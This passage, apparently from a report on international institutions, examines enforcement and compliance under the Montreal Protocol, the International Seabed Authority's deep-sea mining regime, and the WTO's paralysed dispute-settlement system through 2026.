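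China increased its inspections and closed illegal plants. Two further studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because it relied on governments to report production, and a government may not know about illegal production or may not admit to it. Atmospheric measurements provided a check that no government could refuse, at least where scientists had a station downwind. Once the evidence was public, China had strong reasons to act, since the illegal producers were breaking its law and undercutting its law-abiding companies.

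### The first loss of trading rights

The parties never declared China in breach over CFC-11, but in November 2025 they suspended a member's trading rights for the first time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* bars North Korea from trading HCFCs with any other party until it returns to compliance.

North Korea's case had lasted five years. The country reported consuming 72.27 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2019 against a limit of 70.2, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, even though the Multilateral Fund had approved $23.6 million to help it comply. ODP-tonnes weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. North Korea accepted a plan to return to compliance by 2023, when it was supposed to produce no HCFCs, but it reported producing 24.77 tonnes that year. The committee repeatedly asked for an explanation and a new plan, and the parties cautioned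 North Korea three times, but it provided neither.

In 2024 North Korea consumed 51.43 tonnes against a limit of 50.7, an excess of 1.4 percent, and produced 21.61 tonnes against a limit of 17.9, an excess of about 21 percent. The difference between consumption and production, about 30 tonnes, was net imports. The suspension can cut off those imports if exporting countries enforce it, but it cannot stop production at North Korea's own factory.

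The emissions from eastern China were more than a thousand times larger than North Korea's excess. The difference in treatment is partly reasonable, because China stopped the emissions and North Korea ignored the committee. But the procedure relies on governments' own reports, so it works best against a government that reports its breach accurately. It is also easier to punish a government with few allies. North Korea sent nobody to the 2025 meeting, where the other parties suspended its rights without real debate.

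### The Kigali Amendment and a second missing gas

In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced CFCs and HCFCs and do not harm ozone, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Most developed countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036. Developing countries must cut theirs by 80 percent by 2045 or 85 percent by 2047, depending on their group. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

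HFCs were new to the treaty, so adding them required an amendment that governments had to ratify. It entered into force in January 2019, but ten years after its adoption, 22 parties, including Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine, had not ratified it, according to allAfrica. They have little reason to hurry, because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not start until 2033.

The amendment also covers HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Here too, atmospheric measurements point to more emissions than governments' reports can explain. At the 2025 meeting, the treaty's scientific and technical panels estimated the gap for 2023 at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. A tonne of HFC-23 has 14,800 times the warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the gap equals roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The scientists attributed 30 to 50 percent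 of the gap to eastern China.

The parties have found HFC-23 harder to deal with than CFC-11. All new CFC-11 production for foam was illegal, so China could simply close the plants. HFC-23 often comes from lawful factories making HCFC-22 as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty exempts from its phase-out. In 2025 one delegation proposed asking for more detail on eastern China, and others had the reference removed. China said it was working with researchers to trace the emissions. It asked why other countries were not looking for sources at home and why the United States had delayed publishing its own data.

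Delegates met again in Kigali in November 2026. They encouraged governments to share their atmospheric data on HFC-23 voluntarily and requested more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations, which would mainly fill gaps in the global South, or on measures against illegal trade.

They did agree on money, but on much less than their experts had recommended. The technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The parties approved $695 million, of which only $360 million is new, compared with a record $965 million for the previous three years. In July the United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and Australia said the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The $335 million that the Fund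 carried over supports the donors' case for a cut. But demand for cooling is growing fast, and the new money has to last until the end of 2029. The first HFC limits for the second group of developing countries, which includes India, take effect in 2028, and by 2030 all developing countries must have ended almost all their use of HCFCs.

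## Deep-sea mining: the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) in Kingston, Jamaica, decides who may look for and extract minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. It has 31 exploration contracts in force, but unlike the industry that the Montreal Protocol regulated, commercial mining of that seabed has not yet begun. The United States never joined ISA, and in 2025 it invited companies to apply for American mining permits instead.

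### The common heritage of humankind

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps that lie on parts of the ocean floor, 4 to 6 kilometres down, and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most companies interested in mining them focus on the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned the General Assembly that technically advanced countries might soon divide up the seabed, and proposed that it should belong to everyone.

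The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this idea, making the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") and its minerals the common heritage of humankind. The *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) from IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, lists what this status entails. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area. Mining must benefit humankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries. States may use the Area only for peaceful purposes, and they must share the income from it fairly.

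### What the industrial countries won in 1994

Besides licensing, the 1982 text created the Enterprise, a mining company that ISA would own. It required private miners to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. It also capped seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. About twenty years after commercial mining began, three-quarters of the members could rewrite the system for all members.

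President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, citing these provisions, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. Most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. The Convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, which meant it would take effect a year later. Nearly all sixty ratifications came from developing countries. ISA was about to open without the countries that had the mining technology and could pay most of its costs.

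UN negotiators had been trying since 1990 to resolve the dispute over the Convention's seabed mining rules, and the General Assembly adopted their agreement on 28 July 1994. It cancelled the compulsory technology transfer, the production ceiling and the power of three-quarters of the members to change the mining system. The Enterprise would have to begin with joint ventures, and governments would not have to finance its first mine. Where the agreement and the Convention conflict, the agreement prevails, according to ISA's *Report of the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

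Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. By March 2026 ISA had 172 members, including the European Union.

The agreement also met the main American objections, and the United States signed it the day after the General Assembly adopted it. The Senate has never voted on it. The agreement reserves a seat on ISA's governing Council for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect. IISD reports that in July 2026 the members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined. Developing countries had made concessions partly to bring in the United States, and the industrial countries that did join have no reason to reverse them.

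### From sponsor to contract

A private company needs a sponsoring state that is party to the Convention. The company must have that state's nationality or be effectively controlled by the state or its nationals. A company seeking nodules must normally offer an area large enough for two mines, and ISA keeps half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

The reserved areas have let small states enter the industry, usually with foreign money. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that some official documents now call Naoero, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns both NORI and a contractor that Tonga sponsors.

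The application goes to the Legal and Technical Commission, which examines the company's plan of work and recommends whether the Council should approve it. The Council elects the Commission's 41 members for their expertise. In July 2026 the Commission put off until 2027 a new application from Impossible Metals, which Bahrain sponsors, according to ISA's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026).

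An exploration contract lasts fifteen years, and the Council can extend it by five years at a time. ISA's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 contracts held by 21 contractors in January 2026. Nineteen are for nodules, seventeen of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Eight are for sulphides, which form around hot springs on the seabed, and four are for metal-rich crusts on underwater mountains. Five of the 31 belong to Chinese companies, more than any other country has. The Council approved extensions for all nine contracts that were due to expire in 2026.

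The oldest contracts date from 2001, so some contractors have been exploring for 25 years. Many now spend much less than they planned, and they told the Commission that this was because ISA has no rules for the mining stage.

### How the Council votes

The Council has 36 members. For voting, the 1994 agreement groups most of them into four chambers by economic interest.

| Chamber | Seats | Votes that can save a plan |
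|---|---|---|
| Largest consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 2 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 2 |
| Largest exporters of the same metals | 4 | 2 |
| Developing countries in the other 24 seats | Varies | Half of those voting |

If the Commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. For example, if 34 of the 36 members vote to reject a plan and the two who vote against rejection are both in the four-member investors' chamber, the plan passes because that chamber has no majority for rejection. A recommended plan also passes if the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days. The Council may still approve a plan that the Commission does not recommend, but only with two-thirds in favour and no chamber with a majority against.

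This design protected industrial countries from a developing-country majority that might refuse their companies licences for political reasons. It also gives the Commission, a group of experts, most of the real power over individual applications.

Two well-placed governments can save a licence that almost everyone opposes. But the Council must adopt rules for mining by consensus, so a single government can block the rules under which the licence holder would work.

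### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The Seabed Disputes Chamber consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg. A state accepts the Chamber's compulsory jurisdiction by joining the Convention. Contractors can also bring cases there against ISA, much as steelmakers could sue the High Authority. The Convention does not let the judges strike down ISA's rules or decide whether it used its discretion wisely.

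The Chamber's first task was to advise on the responsibilities of states that sponsor mining companies. Nauru worried that an accident at a mine it sponsored could cost more than the country could pay, and at its suggestion the Council asked the Chamber for an opinion in 2010. The judges answered in February 2011 that a sponsoring state has a duty of due diligence, which means it must pass adequate laws, enforce them and do its best to make the company comply. If it has done this and the company still causes damage, the state does not have to pay.

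The judges applied the same standard to rich and poor countries, since otherwise companies could set up wherever the rules were weakest. They also recognised that nobody may be liable if the sponsoring country has been diligent and the company cannot pay, and suggested that ISA could set up a trust fund for such cases. Fifteen years later, governments had still not agreed on liability rules for mining, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026).

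### Nauru and the two-year rule

The industrial countries feared that opponents of mining could block it by never finishing the rules, so the 1994 agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to complete them within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and a company applies, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan, using the Convention and whatever rules exist.

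Nauru invoked this rule on NORI's behalf in June 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023 that the Council missed. Governments disagreed about whether the rule required them to approve an application or allowed them to refuse one. In July 2023 the Council declared that nobody should mine without rules and set itself a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

The deadline made delegates negotiate faster, but it could not make them agree. The only pressure it created was the risk that a company would apply to mine before a code was adopted, and no company has. NORI could have applied to the ISA from July 2023, but its parent company turned to the US government instead.

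The code was still unfinished in late 2026. In March, the Council discussed 29 of its 32 open issues, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, wanted to finish it that year, but the July session ended without agreement. Governments had until 1 October to send in written proposals, and talks resume in 2027. Governments still disagree about how to share the income, price environmental damage and compensate countries that mine the same metals on land.

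### A permit from Washington

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in the Area. The order relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 law that Congress meant as a stopgap while governments negotiated the Convention. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws at the time and later joined ISA.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles the permits, issued a rule in January 2026 that lets a company apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day (Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). It asked to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier application. The agency found the application complete in May, and the company expects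 a decision by the end of March 2027. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences.

Parts of the area overlap with the ISA contract areas of the company's subsidiaries. Applications under the American law also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that ISA has reserved for the Enterprise. In July 2026 the United States told the Council that it had not approved any application.

### ISA's inquiry and NORI's lawsuit

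In July 2025 the Council asked the Commission to find out whether any contractors were helping others to mine outside the Convention. All 21 contractors replied that nothing put them at risk of breaching their contracts. In March 2026 the Commission singled out NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, both subsidiaries of The Metals Company, for closer attention. It asked NORI whether it had shared exploration data outside its contract. Greenpeace says that the American application drew directly on data the subsidiaries had collected for the ISA.

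NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions. The Commission's chair replied that she could not answer until the Commission next met. NORI then sued ISA in June, as did the Tongan company. These were the first contentious cases to reach the Chamber.

ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order* (2026) sets out the Chamber's interim decision of 18 July in NORI's case. The judges did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, but they unanimously ordered ISA to follow due process and give NORI enough information to answer the questions properly. They reasoned that due process lies outside ISA's discretion, so they could rule on it without judging how ISA used that discretion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) concludes that contractors can now challenge ISA at the start of an investigation, without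 waiting for a penalty.

Within days the Council extended NORI's contract, which was about to expire. Many governments stressed that the extension did not clear the company. The Council gave the Commission until the end of its second meeting of 2027 to provide the contractors with the information they wanted. The United States could therefore issue a permit before NORI has to answer. By contrast, in 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel maker under administration less than three months after the company's report.

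ISA can suspend or end a contract, or fine the contractor, but normally only after the contractor has had a chance to go to court. NORI's lawsuit suggests that it still values its contract. That gives ISA some leverage, which will shrink if NORI's parent company receives an American permit for the same seabed.

### Whether to mine, and under whose rules

By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause. They argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea life to judge what mining would destroy, and that some of the damage could be permanent. President Surangel Whipps Jr. of Palau told ISA's Assembly that governments were writing rules "atop a foundation of scientific uncertainty", according to the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025). The coalition argues that ISA is struggling to supervise exploration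 and is not ready to supervise mining. Some delegates doubt that ISA's share of mining income would be large enough to justify the harm to countries that mine on land.

Supporters of mining under a code reply that the Convention set up ISA to organise mining for everyone's benefit, and that delay has drawbacks. The Metals Company (TMC, 2026) says its two subsidiaries have spent hundreds of millions of dollars expecting fair rules. It also argues that collecting nodules would do less harm than mining on land. Carvalho has argued that the seabed "needs rules now", partly because of the American plans.

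Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition argues in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* that a mining code would not necessarily bring back companies that have found a faster route. But a moratorium would not stop them, because it would bind only the ISA's members. It could also reduce research, since contractors carry out many of the environmental studies and already spend less when they see no prospect of mining. The case for waiting is therefore stronger on scientific grounds than as a response to the United States.

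The American government argues that the Convention cannot bind a country that never joined it, and that seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction is a freedom of the high seas. It also says its own rules set strong environmental standards. ISA's members answer that the common heritage principle has become customary law and so binds the United States. They can point to a 1970 General Assembly declaration of the principle, which the United States voted for. But the declaration left the details to a later treaty, and Washington has since accepted the general idea while rejecting the system in the 1982 Convention.

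The United States is right that the Convention does not bind it. Customary international law may still forbid it to license mining, but that is harder to settle because the United States accepts neither the Chamber's jurisdiction nor the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The ISA's Assembly could ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. In July 2026 Russia supported asking for one and China agreed in principle, but others thought the questions needed more work, and the Assembly reached no consensus.

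An American permit would also have limited value abroad. The Convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes from the Area outside its rules, so a buyer or processor in a member state could face a legal challenge. The Metals Company is incorporated in Canada, and its main engineering partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland. Both countries belong to ISA and could act against them under their own laws, even though ISA has no authority over the United States.

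## Trade disputes: the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva has 166 members and compulsory jurisdiction over their trade disputes. From 1995, a government that lost a case could not block the ruling. Since December 2019, losing governments have again been able to block rulings by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges to hear the cases.

### A temporary agreement that lasted 47 years

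In December 1945 the United States proposed an International Trade Organization alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Negotiators finished its charter in Havana in March 1948. The charter covered employment policy, commodity agreements and cartels as well as tariffs, which made it broader than the US Congress would accept. In December 1950 the State Department announced that the organisation would not go ahead, as the textbook *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization* recounts.

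During the talks, governments had already agreed to cut tariffs, and eight of them did not want to wait for the charter. On 1 January 1948 they began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally, and it stayed provisional for 47 years. Its drafters had left enforcement to the charter, so GATT had two short articles on disputes and no court. In the summer of 1948 the Netherlands complained that Cuba charged a consular tax of 5 percent on goods from some countries and 2 percent on goods from others. The chairman of the session ruled, in one sentence, that GATT's ban on discrimination covered such taxes.

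Governments later sent disputes to panels, small groups of neutral experts, mostly diplomats. But GATT took every decision by consensus, so the respondent could veto the appointment of a panel, the adoption of its report and any retaliation, as Hudec (1999) explains in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*. Reports that members had not adopted were not binding. Members authorised retaliation only once, by the Netherlands against the United States in the early 1950s, and the Dutch never carried it out.

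### What the weak system achieved

Governments whose complaints were upheld under GATT usually got at least part of what they wanted, although the accused government could stop the procedure at any point. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) traces all 207 complaints that governments filed from 1948 to 1989. Panels or the members ruled on 88 complaints and upheld 68. The outcome is known for 67 of those, and in 60, or 90 percent, the complainant got at least part of what it wanted. The respondent removed the measure because of the ruling in 37 cases, removed it for other reasons in 8, and made a partial change in 15.

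Many other complaints ended in a settlement, and some governments gave up. Including these, Hudec and his co-authors identified 139 valid complaints with a known outcome, of which 88 percent succeeded at least partly. This figure depends on how they judged 27 complaints that governments abandoned after deadlock or under pressure. They counted nine as valid and left out the other 18 for lack of evidence. If all 18 were valid, the success rate would fall to 78 percent.

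Hudec attributes the early record to a small club of officials who had negotiated the rules together and wanted the system to work. Losing could also be useful, because a government could blame an unpopular change on GATT. But the early cases were not a fair sample, since the officials who ran the system avoided battles they could not win. Downs and colleagues warn about this selection effect. In the 1980s governments filed 115 complaints, more than in the previous 32 years, and challenged measures that had strong political support in the countries defending them. The success rate fell from 97 percent to 81 percent.

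The last years of GATT offer better evidence of why governments had complied. By the end of 1990 they had agreed on a stronger procedure, though it would not start until 1995. According to Hudec's provisional count, losing governments then blocked 12 of the last 29 panel rulings. The vetoes stopped once the WTO opened. Hudec reasons that a veto had always damaged a system that the vetoing government would want to use later, and that this no longer mattered once a replacement was on the way.

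### The bargain of 1995

American trade policy had given other governments a strong reason to want a new procedure. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government raise tariffs on a country whose practices it judges unfair. In the late 1980s it did this to Japan over semiconductors and to Brazil over pharmaceuticals. Both countries filed complaints with GATT and then withdrew them. Hudec and colleagues call such measures "arm-twisting" and count them among the system's failures.

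The United States, by contrast, brought more GATT cases than any other country and complained that other governments, above all the European Community, could block the rulings it won.

In the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986–94 that created the WTO, members promised to take complaints to the WTO instead of deciding for themselves that another member had broken the rules. In return, the losing side in a dispute could no longer block a panel's ruling. Since this applied even to badly reasoned rulings, the negotiators added an appeals court, the Appellate Body, to correct legal errors.

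The European Community soon challenged Section 301 itself. In 1999 a panel let the law stand because the United States had committed not to use it to judge other members before the WTO had ruled.

### From complaint to retaliation

A case begins with consultations. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complaining government can ask for a panel. In a current case, Brazil complained on 27 July 2026 about American tariffs of 25 percent and 12.5 percent that followed two new Section 301 investigations. Diplomats from the two countries met for an hour and three-quarters in September, and the Brazilians brought 48 questions, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Tarifaço*.

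The respondent may refuse a panel once. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* reported that the United States refused Brazil's request on 24 November, and that Brazil can make a second request on 17 December, which the United States cannot block alone. Once a panel is set up, three independent experts hear the case and write a report.

Until 2019 either side could appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. The WTO's rules gave them 60 days to rule, or 90 at most.

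The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all member governments sit, then adopts the report by reverse consensus, meaning that the report passes unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Since the winner has no reason to agree, adoption is practically automatic. The same rule applies to creating panels and authorising retaliation.

The loser normally gets up to 15 months to change its policy. If it does not, the winner can ask to withdraw trade benefits, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit this retaliation to the harm the continuing breach causes, and the loser does not have to compensate for past harm. The threat of retaliation can be enough to change a policy. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union had prepared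 retaliatory tariffs on goods including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed in the next election. He lifted the steel tariffs in December.

### Brazil's cotton case

In 2002 Brazil complained that US subsidies of about $3 billion a year led American cotton growers to grow more and pushed down the world price. A panel agreed with most of Brazil's claims in 2004, and the Appellate Body upheld its main findings in March 2005. The United States repealed one subsidy and kept most of the others. Brazil went back to the judges, who ruled in 2008 that the United States had still not complied.

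The arbitrators who set the amount of retaliation in 2009 dealt with two kinds of subsidy. For payments that lowered the world price, Brazil asked for about $1 billion a year, its estimate of the harm to growers everywhere outside the United States. The arbitrators allowed $147.3 million, the harm to Brazil alone. The other subsidy was a programme of government guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of American crops. Here the arbitrators set a formula that rose with the amount of credit guaranteed, and for 2010 it gave about $682 million:

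$147.3 million + $682.0 million = $829.3 million

Raising tariffs on American goods would also make them more expensive for Brazilian factories and consumers. The arbitrators therefore allowed Brazil to withdraw benefits in other fields, such as patent protection, once its retaliation passed a certain threshold. Brazil announced tariffs on 102 kinds of goods, affecting $591 million of trade, and planned to take the remaining $238 million from intellectual property and services, which brought American drug and software companies into the cotton dispute.

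In April 2010, just before the tariffs were due to start, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in October 2013. A year later it made a final payment of $300 million, and Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge American cotton subsidies while the new US farm law was in force.

The United States paid Brazil a total of roughly $800 million, less than Brazil could have imposed in retaliation for 2010 alone. It also trimmed its credit guarantees, but cotton subsidies continued in a new form. Brazil got this result after twelve years of litigation, and it had a large market that American exporters wanted to keep. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling and could retaliate by up to $21 million a year. It has never done so,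 and the United States has not changed its law to comply.

This difference gives some reason to doubt how much the judges themselves achieved. Bown (2004) found that developing countries gained more from their complaints under the WTO than under GATT, but also that the threat of retaliation influenced the results. It may therefore be too early to credit the WTO's more legal procedure for the gains. He considers whether these countries had instead become better at choosing which cases to bring.

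Losing governments can also delay. In 2001 the United States lost a case about duties on Japanese steel. In April 2026, in a status report numbered 269, it was still telling the WTO that it would confer with Congress about the remaining changes, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's (USTR) *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). The United States itself complains about the European Union's slow approval of genetically modified crops.

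### How one member stopped the court

The negotiators removed the respondent's veto over rulings, but every member can still veto judges because the Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by ordinary consensus. The United States used this influence from the start. When a small committee interviewed candidates from 23 countries for the first seven seats, only the United States could informally object to names, according to Third World Economics.

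In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, citing rulings he had taken part in. His colleagues warned that linking reappointment to particular cases threatened their independence. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. From 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal, and that judge's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration kept the block in place.

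### The American complaints and the replies

American officials say that the judges created obligations that governments had never agreed to. Many of the disputed rulings concerned dumping, the sale of exports below their price at home. Suppose a Mexican firm sells a steel sheet for $100 at home. It sells one sheet in the United States for $90 and another for $110, so its average American price is also $100. Under a method called zeroing, American officials would have counted the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, instead of letting the $10 surplus cancel it. The duty would have been 5 percent, based on $10 of dumping on $200 of sales.

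The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, relying partly on a duty to compare prices fairly. The United States replied that no treaty text banned the method, and that the anti-dumping agreement requires judges to accept a national authority's reading if the text permits it. Some panels agreed with the United States. In December 2007 one panel openly declined to follow the Appellate Body in a case Mexico had brought. The Appellate Body overturned that panel's decision in 2008 and said that panels should follow earlier appeal rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. American officials saw this as a second breach, because WTO rules do not make earlier rulings binding.

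The United States also complained that the Appellate Body, in its last years, often took longer than 90 days and stopped asking the parties to agree to the delay. This is the simplest American complaint, since the limit is explicit. Defenders answer that appeals had become longer and more complicated, and that empty seats made the delays worse. On precedent, they say that exporters need the same practice to get the same answer each time. Governments still tend to distance themselves from rulings they lose. When the European Union accepted a panel report on Indonesian fatty acids in 2026, it said that the panel's reasoning should not set a precedent, according to Freight News' *WTO members adopt panel report regarding EU duties on fatty acids* (2026).

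The complaint about overreach is more fundamental because it concerns who can correct a judge. USTR says that if the judges add to the treaty, the United States becomes subject to rules that Congress has not approved. Three-quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation that overrides the judges, but they never have, because they prefer consensus and the government that won the case would normally object. The United States was therefore right that members had no practical way to reverse a ruling. The only control a single government still had was to block appointments, which stopped the court for everyone.

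Other members cite a rule that they must fill vacancies on the Appellate Body as they arise, which Third World Network describes as an obligation of good faith. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit for appeals, denied that rulings create binding precedent and told judges not to add to members' obligations. The United States rejected it, saying that the judges had already ignored such limits. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* notes critics' complaint that American officials deflect the question of what would restore the Appellate Body. In April 2026 USTR said that members should first consider "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system". The United States no longer wants independent judges to have the last word on its trade laws, and its rejection of Walker's text suggests that deadlines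 and precedent were never the main obstacle.

The WTO was unusual because its founders chose outside experts as judges, whereas government representatives do the judging on the aviation council. But a judge who wanted a second term needed the approval of every government, including any that had just lost a case before that judge. A single long term would have removed that pressure, though any government could still have vetoed new judges. Appointment by majority vote would remove the veto, but a large member might then refuse to obey judges it had voted against.

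### Appeals into the void

Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The appeals court has no judges, so appeals stay pending indefinitely. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from binding it by appealing. The table compares what a respondent can do at each stage.

| Stage | GATT, 1948–1994 | WTO, 1995 to December 2019 | WTO since then |
|---|---|---|---|
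| Creation of a panel | Veto | Delay by one meeting | Delay by one meeting |
| Adoption of the ruling | Veto | Cannot block | Can block by appealing |
| Retaliation | Veto | Cannot block | Can block by appealing first |

By September 2026, governments had made 25 appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, four of them in the past year, according to the WTO's legal director (*Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, Mail & Guardian, 2026). In 2020 the United States appealed a ruling against its Section 301 tariffs on China. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the body for the 95th time and, at the same meeting, appealed a ruling against some of its clean-energy tax credits.

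Members that defend the Appellate Body have also filed appeals that it cannot hear. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. The European Union appealed in November 2025 after losing to Indonesia over steel duties, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025).

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In the winter of 2025–26, members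 also authorised the European Union to retaliate against the United States over duties on Spanish olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

Governments now use the system much less. Hudec counted 98 cases in the WTO's first 3.3 years, or about 30 a year, compared with about 8 a year since the Appellate Body collapsed. In the cases that succeeded, the losing government agreed to accept the result, as under GATT. Losers can also use the threat of an appeal to bargain. China won a panel report in July 2026 in a dispute over Türkiye's measures on electric vehicles, but the two governments have asked the WTO to postpone the report's adoption until 17 December while they talk.

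Brazil's new case is unlikely to restore the bargain members made when the WTO was founded in 1995. If a panel rules against the Section 301 tariffs, the United States can block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 a group of members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the Appellate Body. The WTO's rules already allowed two governments to send a dispute to arbitration without other members' consent. Participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals among themselves and not to appeal to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award is binding.

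The ministers' statement *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (WTO, 2026) lists 34 participants, including Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Counting the European Union's 27 states separately, that makes 61 of the WTO's 166 members. India, Indonesia and the United States have not joined, and neither have many governments that want the Appellate Body back. In November 2026 a proposal to appoint new judges had 132 sponsors, more than twice the 61 members participating in March.

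The arrangement had decided two appeals by then. The 2025 appeal concerned Chinese court orders that stopped European companies from enforcing their patents abroad. The 2022 appeal concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia lost on most points and changed its duties, but in October 2025 a panel found that it had not fully complied, Lexis+ reported. Colombia did not block that report, and then issued a government resolution that it said removed the remaining faults. Colombia, which also speaks for the sponsors of the proposal to revive the Appellate Body, showed that a state can accept a defeat it could have obstructed.

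Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of the arrangement, because its main effect is that participants give up the option of blocking rulings. That is plausible but hard to test, since most participants trade under these rules without suing each other. The arrangement's clearest limit is that it covers only its members, so Brazil cannot use it against the United States, nor can the European Union use it against Indonesia.

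### A hundred refusals

In June 2022, ministers promised a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024. Members missed that deadline, and no one had reported any movement on dispute reform since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

Ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, hoping at least to agree on a plan for further talks on reforming the WTO as a whole, but they failed. The United States wanted a longer extension of a 1998 ban on customs duties on digital products such as films and software downloads. Brazil and Türkiye blocked it, the ban lapsed, and the United States then refused to endorse the reform text. India opposed a substantive plan in any case (Spisak 2026, *WTO reform after Yaoundé*).

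Spisak traces the failure of the talks to incompatible ideas of what the WTO is for. The United States questions the rule that members must treat all trading partners equally. India sees attempts to loosen the consensus rule as a way for large powers to write rules without poorer countries. China defends the existing principles but will not discuss its own subsidies as a cause of the strain. Spisak reports that after the talks collapsed, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, predicted a "limited role" for the WTO.

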